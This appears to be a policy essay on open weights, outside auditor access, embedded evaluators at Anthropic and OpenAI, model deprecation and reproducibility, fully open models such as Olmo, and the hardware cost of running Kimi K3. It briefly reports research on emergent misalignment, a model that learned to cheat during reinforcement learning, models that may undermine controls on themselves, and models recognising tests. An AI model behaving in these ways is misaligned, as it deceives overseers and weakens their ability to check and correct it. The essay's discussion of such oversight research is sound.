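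Even the explanation didn't depend entirely on open weights. If every open model had disappeared in early 2025, OpenAI would probably still have found the toxic persona and published it, but the independent evidence would not exist. Soligo's group reached a similar conclusion by a different method, and Vetter's group repeated OpenAI's method on other companies' models. Without their work, everyone would have had to rely on OpenAI's analysis of its own product. Research on the timing of the effect and on why it varies between models would also have been much harder. Most of the open models involved were fairly old and small, so the newest releases added little to these benefits.

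Studies using open weights or an API have not settled whether the strongest models are still vulnerable. The only closed model Schreiber and Goldstein tested was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI's paper covered GPT-4o and o3-mini but not o3, its most capable reasoning model at the time. A later study by Anthropic researchers, led by Monte MacDiarmid (2025), found the effect in a model that had learned to cheat during the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses in production. Outsiders could not have run that experiment on Anthropic's models. Researchers with internal access can test the best models, but the developer decides which tests to run and which results to release.

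### The case for giving outsiders deeper access

The alternative to publishing weights would be for closed developers to let outside researchers look inside their models. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the best-known argument for this in January 2024, when outside auditors of leading closed models could usually do little more than send questions and read answers. The paper distinguishes several levels of access:

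- black-box access, which means inputs and outputs only;
- grey-box access, which adds limited internal information, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible next words;
- white-box access, which includes the weights, the activations and the ability to fine-tune;
- outside-the-box access, which covers information about the model's development, such as training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

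One argument against relying on black-box tests is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones will expose a problem and can easily miss rare failures. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers without correcting the underlying fault. White-box access lets auditors calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, study the mechanism behind it, and use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access lets them trace a problem to a decision or a dataset.

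The history of emergent misalignment mostly supports this. OpenAI's toxic-persona feature became more active before tests of the model's answers found anything wrong. But the discovery itself doesn't fit the scheme well, because a developer can evidently offer one white-box technique without the others. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that black-box and grey-box access do not allow, yet OpenAI sold it to people who could see nothing inside the model.

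The opposing case is weaker than it sounds, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that auditors need and doesn't claim that further access would be useless. Its defense is that black-box access works for any type of model and gives concrete evidence of how a system behaves.

Casper and colleagues also proposed "de facto white-box" access, under which researchers could run any analysis of a model on the developer's servers but could not copy its weights. Developers could offer this through a specialised API or in a secure room, backed by legal agreements. This is a form of the structured access that commenters recommended to NTIA. It is technically plausible, since shared services already provide remote access to the internals of some open models.

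In principle, such a service could have supported nearly all the work described above. Soligo's group needed to fine-tune a model, record its activations and edit them while it ran, and Schreiber and Goldstein needed checkpoints, but neither group needed its own copy of the weights. The harder problem is that the developer would control access. It could refuse a project that might embarrass it, or offer the service only for older models. And if running researchers' code on a leading model is expensive, the developer has little commercial reason to offer much access.

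### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began giving a few outsiders much more access than before. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so outsiders should see the evidence and report their conclusions. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

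Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require the redaction of certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. The terms for that work were broader than the October categories. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

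Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a modest companion assessment that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment. It said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

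*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have set out how they will work:

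| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Access | Six staff inside OpenAI, under "scoped rules" | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
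| Publication | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work | Its own report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

The details about Apollo come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those about Transluce from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and whether it got it. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI is covering computing costs but paying no fee.

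Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought well of the four choices but agreed that the pilot was much more restrictive than promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the restrictions may ease.

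The ban on results about internal-only models matters a good deal for research, because outsiders know least about those models and Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise there. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company during development. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo sells this kind of assessment, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

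These arrangements give outsiders information that model weights don't contain, such as the staffing, computing use and internal results that METR could examine at Anthropic. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and the assessors have gained a lot of it. It is less clear that they have gained the white-box access that Soligo's group relied on, because the terms that Transluce lists include raw reasoning and transcripts but don't mention activations or weights. Embedded assessment and open weights therefore overlap less than they appear to, and a government would be mistaken to count one as a replacement for the other.

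They also serve very few people. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve members in total, and both are there to assess risks within an agreed scope. A doctoral student who wanted to look for a toxic persona in GPT-6.2 Astra would have no obvious way to apply. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence on decisions, but it addresses checking developers' safety claims rather than open-ended research.

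To replace open weights for work on emergent misalignment, a developer would have to accept projects from researchers it doesn't already work with, let them fine-tune a current model and edit its activations, and allow them to publish whatever they found. It would also have to keep that exact model available so that a second group could repeat the experiment.

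## Withdrawn models, open weights and fully open models: which results can be checked

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex by that Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to write code, though people used it for many other things. It had been free during more than a year of testing, as Willison noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* (2023). Researchers partway through a study that used Codex had three days to finish, or they would have to start again with another model.

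Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, based on a search that found 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in the abstract. The true number could be higher or lower, because some of those papers may only have mentioned the model and the search missed papers published elsewhere.

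Their main concern was that nobody could check the papers any more. OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings. If a second group repeated an experiment on GPT-3.5 and got a different result, it could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model had caused the difference.

OpenAI partly relented and said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. It did not explain who would qualify or how long they would have to wait, and it offered access only "for a limited period of time". If Codex's weights had been open, anyone who had saved a copy could have kept using it.

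### Did GPT-4 get worse at mathematics?

A closed model can also change while keeping its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent in three months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. Fortune (2023) wrongly described the test as asking about a single number, 17,077, over and over.

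All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June, without really checking whether the numbers were prime in either month. Developers give a model its abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every update, and then adjust its behaviour with much cheaper fine-tuning. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that people had misread this as a loss of ability.

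Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On the larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The June version of GPT-4 labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite, which was correct about half the time. It had also stopped writing out its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

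The 84 per cent is weak evidence that GPT-4 could recognise primes in March, because the new test was easy. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in 5 or an even digit. Anyone who called those composite and everything else prime would also score about 84 per cent. GPT-4's published answers are consistent with this approach. It correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, but in another answer it wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. So Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right about GPT-4's ability.

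The distinction matters less to a researcher who uses GPT-4 in experiments, because a paper that reported its accuracy on this test in March would have been badly out of date by June, whatever the reason. The dispute was unusually easy to investigate because Chen's group had published its questions and answers and OpenAI still offered both versions.

### What developers promise about old models

In 2023, OpenAI kept a dated version of a model for only three months after replacing it. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Previews can disappear after about two weeks. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026 after six months' notice, but GPT-4o got only three. Once GPT-4o closes in January, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat the discovery of emergent misalignment on the model in which Betley's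 group made it. (OpenAI does say that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a retired model.)

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a model. It acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access to models they need for "ongoing and comparative studies". On 22 January 2027 it will withdraw Claude Opus 4.5, which AISI compared with open-weight models in its simulated attacks in July.

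Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it kept available after retiring it in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and researchers can request API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models.

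On 8 October 2026, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its general release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script that requests the old model will therefore keep running but collect answers from a different one, and researchers may not notice. A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error, which is less convenient for a business but much safer for an experiment. In September, Google also limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had actively used it before, so a group that wants to check someone else's Gemini 2.5 result may not have access.

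Providers can also withdraw the settings a study used. Chen's group had used a "temperature" close to zero, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from a new version of its API in October.

These policies already affect published research. CSET's comparison group included papers on Claude 3, a family of three models. Anthropic has retired all three from its own platforms. Of these, it still offers only Opus 3, by request. Partners such as Amazon set their own retirement schedules. The papers on GPT-2 are older, but anyone can still download that model and rerun the experiments.

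### Three obstacles to checking a result

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examined when a closed model is good enough for research. They focused on studies that draw conclusions about models and identified three problems. Arnett works at EleutherAI, which makes open models, so the group has some interest in the answer.

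The **versioning problem** is that two experiments may use different models under the same name. GPT-4o, for example, had three dated versions, and OpenAI could change which one customers got by default. Even if the weights stay the same, a company may change its hardware or store the weights less precisely, and it rarely announces such changes. Once the company withdraws a version, nobody can check earlier results by rerunning the experiments on it. Neither of the GPT-3.5 versions that Chen's group tested is still available, so nobody can now determine what caused GPT-3.5's apparent improvement.

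A developer could solve most of this by letting customers choose an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable period. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did both and gave credible assurances. Researchers with the weights can run a fixed version if they keep their own copy and record the software and hardware they use.

The **credit assignment problem** arises because a closed product often contains more than a language model. It may add hidden instructions to each question, search the web, filter the answers or use a calculator. An earlier study found that giving a language model a calculator made it better at arithmetic, so if a closed product gets its sums right, a researcher can't be sure whether to credit the model or a calculator. The same uncertainty affects any comparison between two closed products, but a researcher who has a model's weights can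 run the model on its own.

The **information restriction problem** arises when researchers can see a model's text answer but not the probabilities behind it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model understands that a camper without a pillow could fill an old sweater with leaves but not with water. Few people would think of leaves, so the model's first choice may be another word. The researcher therefore needs to check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that reveals the probabilities of words the researcher chooses, though the original GPT-3 did. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different test, and it favours models with more training in answering questions.

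The table summarises their conclusions.

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at all | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the developer solves the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if it also solves the credit assignment problem | Yes |
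| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if it solves all three | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes; the study may also need training data or code |

### When a closed model is enough

The first two rows cover some valuable research. A mathematical proof is right or wrong regardless of which model wrote it, and other people can still check it after the model is withdrawn. If a closed model translates a rare language well once, that shows a machine can do it and gives developers of open models a goal.

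Michaelov and colleagues also recommend closed models for studying how AI affects people. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial chatbots, which include filters and hidden instructions. Researchers who want to know whether those chatbots mislead their users should test the products themselves, because results from an open model without those filters and instructions may not apply.

For most other research on models, they want reviewers to treat the unexplained use of a closed model as grounds for rejecting a paper. That would be a drastic change, since Dong and colleagues found closed models in nearly half of recent language-processing papers. It also seems too strict. A claim about GPT-4o's score on a test can only be checked on GPT-4o, but a claim about language models in general can be checked on any of them, and a second model often provides the better check. Emergent misalignment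 became more credible when other groups found it in open-weight models, and it will remain so after GPT-4o is withdrawn. Anyone could rerun the random-reward experiments on the same Qwen weights and get the same gains, but the gains largely disappeared in other model families.

Being able to rerun an experiment matters most for measurements and comparisons of particular models, which quickly go out of date anyway, and least for general findings that other groups can reproduce on other models. Open weights help with general findings too, but mainly by giving those groups suitable models to test.

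Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't run a large open-weight model rent one from a hosting company, which they say resolves the versioning problem. By their own reasoning, it does so only if the host discloses the numerical precision at which it stores the weights and keeps it the same throughout a study. The advantage over a closed model is that a researcher who doubts the host's results can compare them with another host's.

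### What weights alone cannot show

Even open weights are only sometimes enough, as the last row of the table shows. Weights are the outcome of training, and they don't show which texts the model was trained on or how its abilities developed. So Wu's group had to infer from Qwen's behaviour that its training data included test questions, and Vetter's group could not find out which documents had produced the features behind emergent misalignment.

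*Pythia* (Stella Biderman and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of 16 models that EleutherAI built to answer questions about training. EleutherAI trained models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile and once on a copy with duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model, including one for every thousand steps of training, so a researcher can work out exactly what text a model had been trained on at any checkpoint.

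Biderman's group tested whether models do better on subjects that come up more often in their training data. The researchers gave checkpoints arithmetic problems and trivia questions, and counted how often the relevant numbers and names had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. For roughly the first 65,000 of 143,000 training steps, they saw no clear relationship. After that, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on the more frequent items, while smaller models mostly did not. The researchers could not have learned the frequencies, or when the relationship appeared, from a finished model's weights alone.

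This was a correlation, but checkpoints also let researchers test causes without training a new model from scratch. In another experiment, the group went back to a checkpoint and repeated only the last 7 per cent of training, with masculine pronouns in the text replaced by feminine ones. The new version relied less on gender stereotypes in tests.

### From Pythia to Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since built larger and more capable fully open models. Its Olmo 3 models, from November 2025, have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They come with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which a member of the team wrote.

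Ai2 has also made its training data searchable. In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues described a tool that traces an Olmo model's answer back to the text it learned from:

1. It compares the answer with an index of the training data and finds every stretch of words that also occurs there.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, since a phrase like "on the other hand" would match millions of documents.
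3. It shows the user the documents that contain those matches, with the most relevant first.

For Olmo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, the index covered about 4.6 trillion tokens, and a typical search took less than five seconds. If the model solves a problem correctly, a researcher can check whether the same worked solution was in its training data. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the answer from that document, and the tool can't find documents that express the same idea in different words.

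Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study by Arb Research and several universities that used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to examine paraphrased test questions. The study found that such paraphrases can make a model appear to have improved more than it has. This contamination is harder to detect than the kind found in Qwen because the usual filters look for identical wording. Ai2 also reports that the company Goodfire used the institute's late-stage training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples, then tested ways to fix it.

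The newest release, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026 and returns to Pythia's approach. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as a set of five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, for studying how language models learn. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (oaoage, 2026) counts 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 has also published the full training state, according to the description of its *Olmicro* collection. This includes the temporary values that the training program keeps alongside the weights, so a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint as if it had never stopped.

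Olmicro's design is also more up to date than Pythia's. Only one layer in five uses full attention, while the others keep a running summary of the text. oaoage reports that the largest model therefore needs an estimated 1.55 gibibytes of memory to keep track of a 64,000-token text, compared with 7.50 if every layer used full attention.

Ai2 also trained this model with reinforcement learning, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 37.4 to 77.3 per cent. After what happened with Qwen, such a large gain on that test should arouse suspicion, but sceptics can check this model's training data.

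### The case for public money

Two institutions argued for fully open models in the summer of 2026, while Washington was debating restrictions on open weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the human-centred AI institute, dismisses releasing only the weights as "open distribution". He argues that without the training data, researchers can't study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly the data represents different groups. He wants universities to build leading models themselves, because they can plan beyond the next product and pursue questions that will never bring in revenue.

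Ai2 argues that universities and small laboratories rely on open data, code and models because they could not produce their own, and that American researchers increasingly depend on models from abroad. Both institutions would gain from government support, though neither piece explicitly asks for it. Government support is still the obvious conclusion, because a company that publishes its training data helps its rivals and gets little in return. Most of the benefit goes to other people's research, which is the usual reason for funding science publicly.

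The US government has already made one large investment of this kind. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million to build fully open models and the computing infrastructure for them. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the first systems came online in May 2026. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had a commercial reason to take part. The $152 million is about 2 per cent of what Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024.

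The award serves more than one purpose. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page describes the goal as models that accelerate scientific discovery, and the project's results include MolmoPoint, which points to objects in images. Scientists might get similar help from a closed model or an ordinary open-weight one, but studies of training data and checkpoints require fully open models. A suite like Olmicro is probably much cheaper to build than a model meant to compete with commercial ones.

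Ai2 writes that the clearest measure of open research is the new science it makes possible, but it gives a few examples rather than a count. It also says a fully open model was essential in every case. This is easy to believe for the study of paraphrased questions, which needed the training data. The foundation could get better evidence by requiring an annual list of outside papers that used the data or checkpoints, with a note of what each paper used.

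### Weaker models, high costs and copyright

Fully open models lag behind the best open-weight ones. Olmicro does worse than some base models that specialise in mathematics and code, and newer models such as Qwen3.5 handle long texts better. The lag is partly due to size. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost ninety times as many, and Interconnects calls Olmo 3's base model the best of its size at release.

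This hardly matters for most studies of how language models learn. But only very capable models show some behaviours, such as recognising that they are being tested, and a small model's checkpoints can't show how those behaviours develop.

Closing the gap would be expensive. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 produced Olmo 3.1 Think by extending an Olmo model's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours. The s1 model, which Muennighoff's group made by fine-tuning Qwen, took seven. Ai2's extra training added more than 5 points on AIME problems and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. It only extended the final stage, so the full cost of the model was much higher. A government that mainly wants a capable open model could adapt somebody else's weights for far less money, but it would not know what went into them.

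Copyright is a harder problem because it discourages developers from publishing training data, which is what makes these models useful. A company that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue than one that publishes a searchable copy, and distributing the copy may also infringe copyright. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate website. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, had Books3 removed from the site that hosted the Pile. Unofficial copies still circulate, but a university's lawyers may not let its researchers use them. Experiments on Pythia's data have therefore become harder to repeat, even though the weights are still freely available.

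Developers can avoid the problem by using only text whose licence permits it. EleutherAI and its partners collected eight terabytes of such text for the Common Pile in 2025 and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. These performed about as well as the first two generations of Llama at the same size. They are good enough for many studies of training but far behind contemporary models. Stanford HAI would also accept a thorough, auditable account of the data in place of the data itself. Publishing only this account would reduce the legal risk, but outsiders could not search the text for a test question or retrain a checkpoint on an altered version of it.

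## Running and training a very large open model on a university budget

Most fully open models are small enough for a university to run. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, is far larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and calls it the first open model in its class. K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November, is K3 with much more late-stage training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). It has the same number of parameters, so the calculations below apply to both.

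### Fitting the weights into memory

A chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own memory. The space they take up is easy to work out:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 7 billion × 16 / 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 gigabytes (GB). A good gaming computer can hold that. K3 at 4 bits needs 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB), a hundred times as much. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that many universities have or can rent, holds 80 GB, so the weights alone would need 18 of them.

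In practice, running K3 takes more chips. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on H100s the day after its release and published the logs. According to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the download is 1.56 TB, partly because each block of 4-bit weights also comes with a shared scaling factor. That would fill 20 chips, but Hyperstack needed 32 because the software divides every layer equally among the chips, and K3's layers divide evenly by 16 or 32 but not by 20. With 16 chips, each would have had to hold about 98 GB, and an H100 has only 80 GB.

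Newer chips have more memory, so a university needs fewer of them. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300s as the easiest set-up, though the model "can barely fit". The minimum is 16 with the slightly older B200. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, but its recommendation is meant for companies that serve many customers at once.

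K3 needs much less computation than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights are divided into 896 groups called experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them, so K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. A university group that wants to run K3 therefore has to pay for dozens of chips mainly to store it.

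### Why training takes so much more

With the usual method, fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight takes 2 bytes, and the gradient, which records how the weight should change, takes another 2. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (4 bytes each).

For the 7-billion-parameter model, that comes to 112 GB, which requires two H100s. K3 would need 44.8 TB, or 560 H100s, not counting the activations that the program also stores during training. Moonshot trained K3 with a variant of Muon, a newer method that keeps one running average instead of two. This would reduce the total to 33.6 TB, which still requires 420 H100s.

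Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. The rank-1 adapters in the emergent misalignment studies are its simplest form. In general, the corrected table of weights is:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α* / *r*) × *B* × *A*

*W* is the original table, with *d* rows and *k* columns, which training leaves unchanged. *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, often between 1 and 64. The constant *α* sets the strength of the correction.

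Suppose *W* has the rows (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), and both *r* and *α* are 1. Training has produced the column *B* = (1, 2, 0) and the row *A* = (0.1, 0, −0.2), so the program had to learn six numbers instead of nine. Multiplying each number in *B* by *A* gives the rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0.2, 0, −0.4) and (0, 0, 0). Adding these to *W* gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8, 0.9).

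The saving is far greater in a large model. K3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, and a square table of that width has 51.4 million weights. A rank-16 correction to it has only 229,376, less than half a per cent as many. If a group trained corrections for four such tables in each of K3's 93 layers, the trainable numbers would need about 1.4 GB of memory, at 16 bytes each. With LoRA, training K3 is therefore only a little harder than running it, but both still require holding the 1.56 TB of frozen weights in memory.

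The disadvantage of LoRA is that it restricts the form of the correction. In the example, every row of the correction is a multiple of *A*, so the first and second rows of *W* can only change in the same proportions. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Dan Biderman and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA taught Llama 2 less about programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning did, but also did less damage to the model's other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab sells LoRA training on open models, so it has an interest in that result, but the emergent misalignment studies also found strong effects from rank-1 corrections. LoRA is probably good enough for most experiments with a few thousand examples.

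### Storing the weights less precisely

Quantization reduces the memory needed to store a model's weights. For example, a simple 4-bit method divides the weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.98 and −0.31 by a shared scale of 0.14 and rounds the results to whole numbers between −7 and 7, giving 1, −4, 7 and −2. The computer stores only these whole numbers and the scale. It multiplies each number by the scale to recover the approximate weights 0.14, −0.56, 0.98 and −0.28.

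QLoRA, the method that GitHub described to NTIA, stores a model's weights in 4 bits each and uses LoRA to train a higher-precision correction on top of them. In 2023 its inventors used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single chip with 48 GB of memory.

Moonshot reduced the harm from rounding by simulating it late in K3's training, so the model learned to work with imprecise weights. A researcher who runs K3 at 4 bits is therefore using it as Moonshot intended. At 16 bits, the weights of K3.1 Pro would take up 5.6 TB (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

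Other people have since compressed K3 much further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits per weight, which lets the model run on one machine with eight H200s. *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, uploaded by an individual user, qtum, comes in two versions of about 580 and 540 GB, or little more than 1.5 bits per weight. Both versions run on one machine with eight H100s and 2 TB of ordinary memory. The smaller one leaves out 64 of the 896 experts.

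The uploader measured both versions' perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a sample of text, with 1 being a perfect score. The larger version scored 1.92 and the smaller one 1.96, each with an error of about 0.05, so leaving out the experts made no clear difference on that text. But predicting ordinary text well doesn't mean a model can still solve hard problems. If a researcher found an odd mechanism in one of these copies, she would also have to check that the compression had not caused it. The copies are most useful for testing an experiment's code cheaply before renting enough chips to run the original model.

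### The price of an experiment

In late November 2026, a B300 cost $10.85 an hour to rent and a B200 cost $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For the older H100, customers of specialised cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Hyperstack's run in July cost $2 per chip, but on terms that let the company take the machines back at any time.

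At these prices, eight B300s cost $86.80 an hour, about the same as 32 H100s at $87.68. The table lists the costs of some typical experiments, based on Moonshot's API prices for K3 at its release and $2.74 an hour per H100. The hours are estimates.

| Experiment | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask K3 10,000 questions through the API, with 2,000-token answers | None | $315 |
| Fine-tune all of a 7-billion-parameter model, 10 hours | 2 H100s | $55 |
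| Record activations in a 7-billion-parameter model, 40 hours | 1 H100 | $110 |
| Record activations in K3, 40 hours | 8 B300s | $3,472 |
| Train LoRA corrections for K3, 100 hours | 16 B300s | $17,360 |
| Fine-tune all of K3, 24 hours | 560 H100s | $36,826 |

The first row assumes questions of 500 tokens, at $3 per million tokens for input and $15 for output. To match that price with eight rented B300s, a group would have to finish within about three and a half hours, by generating roughly 1,500 tokens a second. On 16 similar chips, vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single request, or 370 when a smaller model drafted the text in advance. The group would therefore have to process many questions at once, which is possible but takes some expertise. A group that only wants K3's answers is better off using the API.

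Most of the 100 hours for LoRA would go on getting the software to work, running controls and repeating the experiment, because the training itself takes little compute. The s1 team's run on a 32-billion-parameter model took seven chip-hours. K3 uses about three times as many parameters for each token, so the same run should take about 23 chip-hours, or an hour and a half on 16 chips. Real runs are less efficient than that, especially the first few.

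A group with its own machines pays less per hour but has to wait its turn. A comparison between an API and rented hardware can be out of date within months because prices change quickly. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

### What university researchers have

The best-known survey of academic hardware is already out of date. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked academics which chips they could use, how many at a time and for how long, and how much they could spend each month on cloud computing. It then measured what such hardware could do. EleutherAI had trained its one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 64 chips in three days, and the paper estimated that a group with four chips could repeat this in 18 days. Academics could therefore train a small model like this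 from scratch, but K3 is 2,800 times as large.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report to the National Science Foundation, states that few researchers need hundreds of chips for weeks, but many need four to eight that they can use interactively. It also points out that repairing the hardware and keeping the software up to date cost money.

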